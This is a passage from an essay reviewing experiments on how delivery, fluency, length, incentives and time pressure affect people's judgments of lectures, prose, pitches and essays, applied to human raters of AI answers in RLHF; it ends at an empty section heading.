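Students usually attend lectures to learn something or pass an exam, but the students in the first film experiments had little such reason to listen closely. Williams and Ware therefore repeated the design in 1976 with money as a reward for correct test answers. They told half of the students about the money beforehand, when it could still make them listen harder, and the rest only after they had watched and rated the lecture.

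The incentive seemed to make little difference to the total rating score. An expressive lecture still got good ratings whatever its content. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, cited this result against critics who thought the effect came from students with no motivation to learn.

Marsh and Ware reached a different conclusion by reanalyzing data from two of the experiments. They used factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike, instead of adding up all the answers on the rating form. They found five groups, including one about the instructor's enthusiasm and one about his knowledge. In the incentive condition most like a classroom, expressive delivery raised only the ratings of enthusiasm, while content affected the ratings of knowledge and the exam results. When students had no incentive to learn, delivery had more effect than content on all five groups of ratings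 and on the exam.

A total score can hide which ratings changed. Suppose six questions on an 18-item form are about enthusiasm, and a lively lecture raises each of those ratings by one point. The total rises by six, although the students correctly noticed the liveliness and judged everything else as before. Someone who reads the total as a measure of teaching quality will think that charm distorted the students' judgment.

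Preference labels have the same weakness to a greater degree. A rater may correctly judge two answers to be equally accurate and pick the friendlier one, but the label will not show the judgment about accuracy.

The incentive in these experiments also differed from a rater's. Williams and Ware paid students for learning the material, not for rating accurately. The money gave students a reason to follow the content, and better ratings came as a by-product. A rater paid for speed or for agreeing with colleagues has no such reason. Marsh and Ware's results therefore don't show that paying people to rate makes them resist style.

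Strømsø reviews two further experiments, both from 1979, that make the role of incentives less clear. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal filmed a real professor lecturing on the students' own subject. The students rated the lecture and took a test, then did both again a week later, after a chance to read about the topic. Half of them could earn extra course credit on the second test. The researchers found a Dr. Fox effect in only one of four groups: students who could earn the credit but had not studied the reading. Marsh and Ware's result suggests that an incentive should have prevented the effect in that group. One positive result in four may be due to chance, or an incentive may not help people who don't do the work.

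In the other experiment, by Meier and Feldhusen, the lecturer's expressiveness raised every part of the evaluation, while content affected only the rating of how well he explained things. They also told some students that their ratings would affect his promotion and others that he would use them to improve, but the stated purpose made no difference to the ratings. This gives some reason to doubt that telling raters how much their labels matter would make them more careful. However, the consequences fell on the lecturer, and people may judge differently when they have a stake themselves.

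Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined 12 versions of the Dr. Fox experiment in 1982. Expressiveness affected ratings substantially and learning much less, while the reverse was true of content. The researchers warned against assuming effects of the same size in ordinary teaching, because most lecturers are neither as lively nor as dull as the actor. Similarly, two answers from the same AI model may differ far less in style than the two versions of Dr. Fox did, so raters would choose on style less often even if they cared about it as much as his audiences did.

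### "Did you enjoy it?" and "did you learn?"

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original film again, this time to university students, to test several ordinary explanations for the high ratings. They reworded the questions so that agreement was unfavorable, and warned some students about the tendency to agree. They also replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, left out the introduction of Fox as a world expert, and showed the film to a class that had studied game theory.

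The students still rated Fox favorably in every version. The friendly questionnaire and the impressive title therefore do not explain his success well, though both were real flaws in the first study. According to Strømsø, the students who knew game theory told the researchers that the content was meaningless but still described Fox as engaged and entertaining.

Peer and Babad also asked the students whether they had learned anything, which the 1973 researchers had not done. Most said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that the students had enjoyed the lecture without being under the illusion that they had learned from it. Kurtz writes that almost all the students said they had not learned, but Strømsø, who looked more closely at the figures, points out that about 30% said they had. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists the replication as "mixed" in *The Doctor Fox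 Lecture*. That seems fair, since Peer and Babad reproduced the ratings but rejected the most famous interpretation of them.

The 30% is a large minority for a lecture designed to teach nothing, but the other 70% may be more relevant to RLHF. They knew they had gained nothing and still rated Fox well, because the original questions let them reward something other than what they had learned. Raters who only have to say which answer is "better" may likewise reward an answer for being pleasant to read while knowing that it didn't help much.

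Asking people how much they learned does not always produce an accurate answer. Baumeister, Alquist and Vohs (2015) ran four studies that paired factual lessons with irrelevant emotions. People believed they had learned more when the researchers made them emotional, but their test scores did not improve. This happened even when the emotion came after the lesson, too late to have made anyone pay closer attention.

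These results are compatible because most students could tell that they had learned nothing from a lecture with almost no content, but people who have learned some real facts can easily misjudge how many. AI answers usually contain at least some information, so raters are more often in the second situation. A lively answer could make them overestimate how much they learned from it, and asking "which taught you more?" instead of "which is better?" might not remove the error.

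### Easy and difficult prose

In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) looked for an effect similar to Dr. Fox's in writing, which is closer to an AI answer because it usually has no face or voice. He contrasted two possibilities. Academics may value clear writing because it helps them learn, or they may assume that what they can't understand must be advanced.

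Armstrong first compared the prestige of ten management journals, as judged by 20 faculty members, with how hard the journals were to read. The more prestigious journals were harder, with a correlation of 0.67. That could simply mean that good journals publish work on difficult subjects, so he rewrote the conclusions of four published papers to make them easier to read, keeping the content as constant as he could. He cut unnecessary words, replaced difficult ones and split long sentences. For two of the papers he also wrote a harder version by doing the reverse.

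He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A passage with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words has an index of 14. Armstrong's easy versions scored 7.6 to 10.2, the originals 14.0 to 16.7, and the difficult versions above 21. He sent each participant one version of each passage without naming the author or journal. Thirty-two management professors replied, and more than 87% of them had refereed for academic journals. They rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

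| Source of the passage | Easy | Original | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions got the lowest ratings every time, by an average of about 0.8 points. The raters were experts reading about their own field, so expertise did not make them indifferent to style. But the results do not support the advice to write as obscurely as possible, because the two passages Armstrong made harder were rated slightly lower than the originals. One passage, by Parkan and Warren, also accounts for more than half of the originals' total advantage over the easy versions.

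Another possible explanation is that the professors disliked Armstrong's rewriting whether it made a passage easier or harder, since they rated the original highest for all four passages. His easy versions were far simpler than anything in the journals he studied and may have seemed out of place in research. He cut mostly adverbs and adjectives, some of which can affect meaning. For example, cutting "probably" makes a sentence easier to read but strengthens its claim. Armstrong calls the support for his hypothesis modest.

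Oppenheimer's experiments had the opposite result. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he replaced ordinary words in application essays with longer ones from a thesaurus. Student readers judged these versions less favorably than the originals. He also simplified the vocabulary of dissertation abstracts, and readers thought the author more intelligent when they read the simpler version.

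Oppenheimer attributed this to fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. A hard-to-read font also made authors seem less intelligent, although the font was no evidence of their intelligence. When the difficulty had an obviously irrelevant cause, such as faint printing, readers overcorrected and judged the authors to be more intelligent.

Armstrong and Oppenheimer both found that making a text harder did not improve its rating. But simplifying a text lowered its rating in Armstrong's work and raised it in Oppenheimer's. Armstrong had professors assess whether research was competent, while Oppenheimer's student readers mostly judged the person who wrote the text. Academics may take a technical style as a sign that the author belongs to their profession, whereas a needlessly long word in an application essay may seem pretentious.

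So the effect of complexity can vary with the rater and the subject. A dense answer about tax law may impress one rater and annoy another, and the same rater may want technical language from a doctor but not from a recipe. Most current chatbots write fluently, which removes much of the difficulty that Oppenheimer studied. If his explanation is right, fluent prose could raise raters' opinion of a wrong answer, but it gives neither answer an advantage when both answers in a pair are equally fluent.

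### Effects that need a visible person

The lecture experiments combined several kinds of style. *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* describes expressive instructors as using their faces, hands, voices and body orientation. Showing a lecture on film may weaken the instructor's effect on students. *A systematic review of factors influencing student ratings in undergraduate medical education* reports a study at a University of California medical center in which researchers randomly assigned 40 students to attend a lecture or watch a recording of it. The students who attended gave higher ratings.

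In *Beauty Is Talent*, Landy and Sigall (1974) showed that an author's appearance can affect how readers judge a text. Male students read a good or a poor essay about television, either with a photograph of its supposed author, an attractive or unattractive woman, or with no photograph. They rated the essay highest when the author looked attractive and lowest when she looked unattractive, and her appearance made the most difference when the essay was poor. Similarly, in Ware and Williams's experiment, the lecturer's expressiveness had a smaller effect when the lecture was full of content.

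The Landy and Sigall result is hard to apply directly to AI answers, since a rater normally sees no author. The closest equivalent might be the name of a famous model, which an interface can hide by calling the answers A and B. The wider pattern, that irrelevant features influence judgments of poor work more than judgments of good work, may still apply. The students might have been less certain how bad the poor essay was, and so more easily swayed by the photograph.

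Dr. Fox also used jokes, jargon, contradictions and references to unrelated topics, and he sounded confident throughout. A text can have all of these features, but the 1970s experiments never tested them without the actor, so we can't say how much of his success would remain in a transcript.

Experiments on "seductive details", interesting facts that have little to do with the main point, come closer to isolating the effects of text. Strømsø describes studies in which Harp and Mayer gave students science texts with and without such details. Students who read the versions with the details remembered and understood less of the important material. Lehman and colleagues later found that the details harmed readers' memory and understanding even though readers recognized that they were unimportant.

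An entertaining detail may draw a rater's attention away from the claim that needs checking. This would lower the weight of substance in the rating even if the rater gave no credit for entertainment. But a rater who can reread the text is in a better position than a student who has to remember it later. These experiments measured learning, so they do not show that seductive details make people rate a text more highly.

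### How closely the older evaluators resemble raters

The conditions of the main experiments show how little most of these evaluators had to gain from judging well.

| Experiment | Time | Pay and stake | Expertise | Guidelines | Response format | Thing judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly | Pace of the talk | Nothing to gain from an accurate rating | Professionals from other fields | Short questionnaire | Mostly yes or no, for one talk | Live or filmed lecture |
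| Ware and Williams | Film of about 20 minutes | No reward | General-studies students | 18-item form | Scores for one lecture | Filmed lecture |
| Williams and Ware, whose data Marsh and Ware reanalyzed | Film of similar length | Money for correct test answers | Students | Rating form | Scores for one lecture | Filmed lecture |
| Peer and Babad | Pace of the original film | No reward for accuracy | Students, including one class that had studied game theory | Original form, sometimes with a warning | Yes or no, or six-point scales | Filmed lecture |
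| Armstrong | Reader's own pace | No reward for accuracy | Management professors | Instruction to judge research competence | Scores from 1 to 7 for four separate passages | Anonymous prose |
| Landy and Sigall | Reader's own pace | No reward for accuracy | Male students | Questions about the essay and its author | Scores for one essay | Essay, with or without a photograph |
| Oppenheimer | Reader's own pace | No reward for accuracy | Mostly students | Questions about the author or applicant | Scores for separate passages | Prose with varied wording or type |

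Dr. Fox's audience had advanced training, but they were not experts in game theory, the subject of the talk, and they could praise it without any consequence to themselves. In expertise and stake, they were much like a vendor's generalist rating answers to a technical prompt, except that the generalist can lose pay for being slow. They therefore don't match the careful human evaluators whom people often contrast with crowdworkers rushing through unfamiliar material for money.

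The raters and Fox's audience also answered similar questions. Google's 2024 rule told raters without specialist knowledge to rate the parts of a prompt they understood, and Fox's audience had little choice but to do the same. They could judge whether he seemed interested and whether the talk sounded organized. Their answers to those questions were quite reasonable, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the talk's content.

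Fox's audience listened to him for an hour but could not pause to look something up or make him repeat a sentence. A rater with ten minutes can reread a suspicious claim and search for it, so the shorter task may allow better checking if the rater uses the time for it. An expert might have exposed Fox during the question period, but his audience lacked the relevant knowledge and did not know what to ask.

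The clearest difference is that people in all of these experiments scored lectures or passages separately, rather than choosing between a full lecture and an empty one or between two versions of the same paragraph. Seeing answers side by side might reveal missing content, but it would also make it easier to see which answer looks more polished.

The experiments are also better evidence about empty or sparse content than about false content. In their studies after the 1973 lecture, Ware and Williams removed correct teaching points and added filler, and the studies of prose mostly changed the wording. A typical bad AI answer may be coherent, specific and wrong. Most of Peer and Babad's students noticed that the nonsense had taught them nothing, but a reader who gets a clear explanation from a false answer may have no such warning, because the reader has learned something and will notice that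 it is false only by knowing or checking the facts.

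## Field studies of investors, students and paid essay markers

Most people in the laboratory experiments faced no consequences for misjudging a lecture or essay. Investors who back a weak company lose money, and students who learn little calculus struggle in the engineering courses that require it. If style sways only people who face no consequences, investors and students should resist it. Paid markers of test essays have no such stake, but their work is more like that of people who rate AI answers.

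### Investors and one-minute pitches

Start-up accelerators give young companies a small investment and coaching. Many ask applicants for a short video introducing the founders and their idea. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 such videos from applicants to five American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. The median video lasted 68 seconds. Each accelerator offered the same amount of money to every successful applicant in a given year, so the decision was yes or no.

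Hu and Ma used software to score the founders' faces, voices and words, and combined the scores into one index of how positive and passionate the delivery was. As a check, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the more positive video in each of a set of pairs. The workers agreed with the software on about 89.5% of pairs.

The accelerators funded 8.5% of applicants. A start-up that scored one standard deviation higher on the index was three percentage points more likely to be funded, an increase of about a third. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the fifth of start-ups with the liveliest delivery and 6.1% of the fifth with the flattest. For a rough comparison with a preference label, we can pair one start-up from each of these two groups. If exactly one of the pair gets funded, it will be the lively one about 68% of the time.

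The effect of delivery on funding hardly changed when Hu and Ma controlled for the founders' education, work history and start-up experience. Lively founders might still run better companies in ways these measures miss, so Hu and Ma also allowed for unmeasured differences. The effect survived even when they assumed that these differences mattered twice as much as the measured ones. It became indistinguishable from zero only when they also assumed that a complete set of facts would predict every funding decision perfectly.

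An experiment with an actor avoids part of this problem because the same person can deliver every version of a pitch. emlyon, a French business school, describes one in which researchers filmed an actor pitching with more or less gesturing and figurative language. Experienced investors each watched one version, believing the pitch was real. They responded to gestures that helped portray the venture. Such gestures may make an idea easier to understand, so the investors were not necessarily wrong to respond to them.

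Hu and Ma followed start-ups that had received early funding by 2017 to see whether those with livelier pitches did better. By July 2019, the livelier ones tended to have fewer employees and less further venture capital, and were less likely to have a working website. Hu and Ma think this is because investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders, and don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a business. An accelerator might, for example, give points for quality and delivery, and fund any company with ten or more in total. A founder with no points for delivery would need ten for quality, but one with two points for delivery would need only eight. The lively companies it funds would then usually be weaker on average, even if liveliness has no effect on how a company performs.

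Hu and Ma acknowledge that this explanation depends on assumptions about how quality varied among lively and flat applicants. They compared later performance only among funded companies. They also had too few stock-market listings and acquisitions to study the rare huge successes that venture investors hope for. An investor looking for one such company in a hundred might accept more failures among the rest.

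In another experiment, 102 master's students at Yale who had studied entrepreneurial finance each watched ten pitches, decided which companies to back, and estimated their chances of survival. They favored lively pitches even though they earned extra course credit for choosing companies that had done well and for accurate estimates. For each standard deviation increase in liveliness, they rated a company's chance of survival about two percentage points higher, while the actual survival rate among funded companies was 11.7 points lower.

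Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the resulting bias to false beliefs about the companies and 18% to a taste for lively presenters. The 82% includes the students' failure to mark lively companies down, although the survival record would have justified lower marks. If we count only how much delivery moved their choices, the same estimates give about 4.4 percentage points through beliefs and 6.7 through taste, so taste may matter more than the 18% suggests. In RLHF, checking answers might help raters who think a friendly answer is more accurate, but it won't change the minds of those who simply like friendly answers.

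These investors and students had something to gain from judging well, and delivery still influenced them. However, most of the index came from the voice, with weights of 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for a pleasant tone, but only 0.06 for warm language. A written AI answer has no voice, so the separate results for words are more relevant. Founders who used warm, friendly language got funding more often, while those who talked more about their ability got it less often. That gives some reason to expect a friendly tone to help an AI answer, but little reason to expect an effect as large as that of the whole performance.

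### Calculus ratings and later grades

Accelerators choose whom to fund, which complicates any comparison of later results. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided a similar problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Students could not pick a popular calculus professor, and even those who disliked the subject had to take later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that depended on it.

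All sections of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor graded one exam question for all the students in the course, so a generous professor could do little to raise the grades of his or her own section. Carrell and West estimated separately how much each professor improved students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Professors' rank in the ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank for effect on calculus results and −0.31 with their rank for effect on results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for effect on later results ranked sixth in the ratings.

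Asking students directly about learning did not solve the problem. Professors who scored well on "Amount you learned in the course" tended to have students who did worse later, although the evidence was a little weaker for that question than for some others. In Peer and Babad's repeat of the Dr. Fox film, most students could tell that they had learned nothing from an empty lecture, but it is harder to tell which of two real courses will help more in a year's time.

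Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors saw in advance, while experienced ones taught more broadly. They also consider another possible explanation, that students disappointed by their calculus grade worked harder afterwards.

The researchers did not measure delivery, so their results can't show that students gave high ratings for charm. The students may have correctly noticed which professors prepared them well for the exam. If so, their ratings reflected one kind of substance and missed another that was not yet visible. Raters of AI answers can be in the same position. A programmer can see that code runs without knowing that it will be hard to change six months later.

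The differences between professors were also small. Moving from an average professor to one a standard deviation better raised a student's result by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses. Carrell and West's statistical model implies a correlation of about −0.15 between short-term and long-term teaching effectiveness, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their ranking of professors, which is based on that model, makes the conflict look much stronger, with a correlation of −0.68. The finding that popular professors harmed later learning therefore needs some caution.

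### Student ratings in 97 studies

Researchers have compared ratings with exam results at many other universities, usually in courses where different instructors teach separate sections and all students take the same test. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the instructor's rating and students' achievement. For decades, defenders of student ratings cited this as evidence that students learn more from instructors they rate highly.

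In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argued that small studies had inflated the figure. Some had only five sections, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will report very large correlations, and Cohen gave those studies as much weight as the large ones. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this in Cohen's data, the correlation for instructor ratings fell to 0.27.

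They then gathered 97 comparisons from 51 articles. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.23 before they corrected for small studies. Most of these courses had not assigned students at random, so a popular instructor might have attracted stronger students. When they used only results that accounted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, and again corrected for small studies, the correlation was −0.04. They concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated, and that universities focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching.

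Some defenses of student ratings come from the IDEA Center, which runs its own rating system. Shortly before Uttl and colleagues published their analysis, Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, argued that students can give useful feedback because they repeatedly see what happens in the classroom. Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, urged readers of critical studies to ask whether the design supports the conclusion and whether it applies elsewhere. Benton and Ryalls's argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ratings contain no information, since a student may know that a professor arrived late and explained things badly, whatever the exam results. Neither argument refutes the statistical correction.

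More seriously, a low correlation does not show that students judged badly, because a section's exam average depends on much besides the instructor, including which students are in it. By a rough calculation from Carrell and West's estimates, even a rating that perfectly measured the instructor's effect on calculus results would correlate only about 0.21 with the exam average in a section of 20 students. A correlation near zero is still disappointing, even against that low maximum. We also can't tell from it whether ratings followed charm, easy grading or nothing in particular.

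Raters of AI answers may have an easier task in this respect than students rating professors. Professors who teach the same syllabus differ little in how much their students learn, while one of two AI answers may be right and the other wrong. The larger the difference in substance, the more it influences the choice, even when raters give substance only modest weight.

### Essay length and SAT scores

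In 2005, the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its college-entrance test. Two trained markers scored each essay from 1 to 6 for overall quality, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point. According to a New York Times article that year, markers were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it.

Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, counted the words in the scored sample essays that the College Board had made public. The shortest, at about 100 words, got the lowest score, and the longest, at about 400, got the highest. Perelman said that someone who graded the samples by length, without reading them, would be right more than 90% of the time. He also found factual mistakes in essays with high scores, but the markers had followed their guide, which told them to judge the writing and not the correctness of the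 facts.

Perelman's sample probably made the connection between length and score look stronger than it is in ordinary marking. Test organizers choose sample essays as clear examples of each score, so the samples include a larger share of very weak and very strong essays than a normal pile, where most scores fall in the middle. College Board researchers later examined a larger set of essays from real sittings and found that length was still an important predictor of scores, though weaker than in Perelman's sample.

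Testing organizations also reply that longer essays often deserve their scores. A student who fills two pages in 25 minutes probably had more to say, or writes more fluently, than one who stops after a paragraph, and examples and explanations take up space. The correlation between length and score therefore reflects both a reward for length itself and a reward for the better content that tends to come with it, and records of ordinary marking can't separate the two. An experimenter could separate them by adding empty sentences to an essay and asking other markers to score the padded version, much as Ware and Williams replaced teaching points with filler.

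The time limit gives markers a reason to use length as a clue to quality. At 250 words a minute, reading a 400-word essay takes a little over a minute and a half. That leaves between 24 and 84 seconds to judge its argument, organization and language and choose a score. Even the GlobalLogic rater with a 15-minute limit had more time, though she also had to check facts, which the SAT markers did not.

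Testing companies commonly monitor markers by giving them some essays that senior markers have already scored. Markers don't know which essays these are, and those whose scores differ too much from the official ones may need retraining or lose the work. This can identify a marker who is careless, tired or unusually harsh, but not a bias that the senior markers share. If they give a long, empty essay a 5, a marker who notices that it says little and gives it a 3 will fail the check. The same can happen when a vendor tests its raters on AI answers that it has already labeled.

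### Why essay markers are the closest match

The table compares the three groups with vendor staff who rate AI answers, whose conditions vary from one employer to another.

| Condition | Accelerator investors | Air Force Academy students | SAT essay markers | Vendor staff rating AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Pitch of about a minute, plus the rest of the application | A whole course | Two to three minutes per essay | Often a fixed limit of several minutes |
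| Pay and stake | Their fund's money | Their own later grades | Pay, and the risk of losing the work | Pay, and the risk of losing pay or work |
| Expertise | Professional investors | Learners | Trained in scoring essays | Varies with the prompt |
| Guidelines | The accelerator's own criteria | Questions on a form | Scoring rubric and sample essays | Written instructions |
| Response format | Fund or reject, with few places | Scores for one professor | One score for one essay | Usually a choice between two answers |
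| Thing judged | Video and application | Months of teaching | Short text by a stranger | Text by an AI model |

Investors and students have a stake in the substance of what they judge, but they learn about it slowly. An accelerator may wait years to find out whether a company survives, and students fill in course evaluations before they take the next course and can tell how well the last one prepared them. Essay markers and most RLHF raters never find out whether their judgments were right, and any feedback they get comes from a supervisor or a monitoring system.

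Like raters of written answers, markers also work with text alone. Evidence that length influences trained markers is therefore more relevant to RLHF than evidence that an actor can charm a lecture audience.

Training gives markers an advantage that many raters lack. Markers may also read hundreds of essays on the same question, so they soon learn what a typical one contains. A rater may go from a recipe to a tax problem to a piece of code in an hour, with little chance to learn what a good answer to each looks like. Length is also likely to be a better clue to quality in a student's essay than in an AI answer, because a student needs effort and ideas to write another page in 25 minutes, while a language model can produce one even if it adds nothing useful.

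The most important difference is that essay markers score one text at a time. A marker reading a 400-word essay has to imagine a better or shorter one, while a rater may have a 100-word answer to compare with the long one.

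## Experiments on time pressure, incentives and expertise

Investors, students and essay markers differ in how much time they have, what they know and what they have at stake, so comparing them can't show which of these conditions helps people resist style. An experimenter can change one condition and hold the others constant. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on persuasion and reasoning. Participants rarely choose between two answers, but the experiments measure how much people rely on good arguments and how much on features that shouldn't matter.

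### Weighing arguments or relying on cues

The elaboration likelihood model is a well-known theory of when surface features persuade people. According to the model, people think about the arguments in a message, which is called "elaboration", when they are able to and have a reason to. This is the central route to an opinion. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's reputation.

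Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested how a personal stake in an issue affects persuasion. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. Half of the students read that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. Some learned that the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a high school class.

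The arguments also varied. The strong version cited evidence, such as a reversal of declining test scores at other universities that had introduced the exams. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long, and the same man read them aloud. The table shows the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardized scale, where higher numbers are more favorable. Students who had heard no proposal averaged −0.18.

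| When the exam would start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised the average attitude by about 1.1 points over weak ones, while the commission's name added about 0.1. Among the other students, the effect of the arguments was about 0.3 and the effect of the name was about 0.7.

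These two effects correspond roughly to the substance weight and the style weight. In the earlier example, haste lowered the rater's substance weight but left the style weight unchanged. The students with no stake gave less weight to the arguments and more to the source, which is worse.

Students in both groups recalled about the same number of arguments afterwards, but the groups apparently differed in how much they evaluated them. A developer who checks that raters have read both answers, for instance by recording how long each stays on the screen, would therefore not know whether they had thought about either.

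Other experiments have found a similar pattern. Chaiken (1980) found that involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of the communicator's likability. Uninvolved readers were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, used a magazine advertisement endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary people. Students who were highly involved in the product were influenced more by the arguments and less by the endorser than students with little involvement. In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, less involved observers of a conversation gave superficial judgments, while highly involved observers followed the arguments no matter which speaker was easier to see.

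### Problems with the model

The line between an argument and a cue is less clear than the model implies. Petty and colleagues objected to Chaiken's experiment because someone can notice that a message has six arguments without considering any of them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue. Similarly, a rater may prefer an AI answer with ten bullet points because the points are good or because there are ten of them.

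A cue can also be reasonable evidence, as a response's length sometimes is for a rater. For example, a student who has no time for the details of education policy can reasonably trust a national commission more than a high school class.

For their "strong" arguments, Petty and colleagues chose ones that had mostly produced favorable thoughts in an earlier group of students. An argument could therefore qualify by being convincing, even if it was unsound. So the model doesn't imply that a rater who thinks hard about a false but plausible answer will find the error.

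The evidence for the model is also uneven. In the 1981 experiment, the interaction between personal relevance and the source's expertise was barely statistically significant. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes later results on this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable". In 2016 Many Labs 3, a large collaboration, tested a related prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Strong arguments were more persuasive, but the researchers did not find the predicted difference between people. Luttrell, Petty and Xu did find it in 2017, using a procedure they considered a better test.

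The model predicts that raters who will never use an answer give less weight to its substance and more to its style. That is plausible, but the effect is probably smaller for raters than in the 1981 study. The students in that study thought they were helping to judge whether a tape was good enough for radio, so they had no particular reason to assess the arguments. Raters are usually instructed to assess the answer, which may partly make up for their having no stake in it.

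### Less time to judge

A deadline reduces people's ability to weigh arguments, however much they want to. It could just make substance count for less in their judgments, or it could also make style count for more, if people rely on surface features instead.

An experiment that Kruglanski and Freund published in 1983 supports the second possibility. People in Israel graded an essay that supposedly came from a pupil of one of two ethnic groups. The pupil's group affected the grade more when the graders were short of time, and less when they expected others to scrutinize their grading. Everyone graded the same essay, so giving its content less weight can't explain the wider gap between the two groups under time pressure. The label itself must have counted for more, perhaps because someone who has read less of an essay has less other information to use.

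Distraction also makes it harder to think about a message, though it differs from having too little time. Petty, Wells and Brock reported in 1976 that distraction can make people either more or less likely to accept a message. A possible explanation is that it interrupts their thinking, so they may miss the flaws in a weak argument and the merits of a strong one. Strong and weak arguments would then have more similar effects, which means a lower substance weight but not necessarily a stronger preference for style.

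More time does not always help. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave students in Nairobi a series of reasoning problems. An extra minute spent on a problem was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of getting it right. This correlation may understate the benefit of time if students spent longest on the problems they found hardest. Nobody reached the generous time limit, so the result also doesn't show what happens when people have to stop before they are ready.

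The reasoning problems also came with all the necessary information, so the students could use extra time only to think. Raters can use it to look things up as well, so extra time should help them more than it helped the students.

A short time limit should therefore lower the weight on substance most when an answer needs outside checking, and less when the error is obvious on a first reading. It may also raise the weight on style. The effect on substance follows almost directly from what the task requires. The effect on style has less support, because an ethnic label on an essay is a different cue from bullet points or a confident tone, and it could be small.

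### A month's income for a right answer

Economists have long suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because they have too little incentive to avoid them. On this view, large stakes should make people think harder and get the answer right. Large stakes may make people think harder, but it is doubtful that the extra thought leads them to the right answer.

Enke and colleagues tested the effect of incentives with 1,236 college students, who first answered two questions for no bonus and then two more of a different kind. In the second part, some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than the median student's monthly income. Each problem had a known correct answer and a well-documented, common wrong answer.

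In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In another, people estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test. They usually overestimate because they ignore how rare the disease is in the group tested. In a third, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. The second and third kinds of problem each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

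| Problem | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus | Extra time with the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | 48% | 56 seconds |
| Probabilities, abstract | 11% | 8% | 142 seconds |
| Probabilities, with counts of people and a diagram | 25% | 33% | 191 seconds |
| Cards with numbers and colors | 19% | 14% | 52 seconds |
| Cards about the legal drinking age | 59% | 62% | 29 seconds |

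The larger bonus made people work about 40% longer on average, but only the improvement on the first kind of puzzle was distinguishable from chance. The researchers had asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results, and the average prediction was that performance would improve by about a quarter when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. They gave each student a number that depended on a digit of the student's phone number, then asked questions such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. With the small bonus, each extra point in the irrelevant number raised the average estimate by about 0.49 points. With a bonus a hundred times larger, the effect was almost the same, at about 0.51 points. The anchoring test is the part of the study closest to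 a measure of style weight.

People improved on the puzzles where they could catch a wrong answer by checking it. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, so anyone who checks will see that the intuitive answer is wrong. Readers can catch the easier errors in AI answers in a similar way, such as by checking a link. In the probability problem, people may think for several minutes and still not know how to use the information they have. Someone with no medical training would have the same difficulty with a subtle error about chemotherapy, and a bonus would not supply the missing knowledge.

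This may also explain why personal relevance changed the Missouri students' judgments so much more than money changed those of the Nairobi students. The Missouri students could already tell strong arguments from weak ones, rating their quality 8.9 and 4.5 out of 11 respectively, so having a reason to think helped them. Many of the Nairobi students also had a reason to think, but they lacked the method.

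### Pay per task, an accuracy bonus and living with the result

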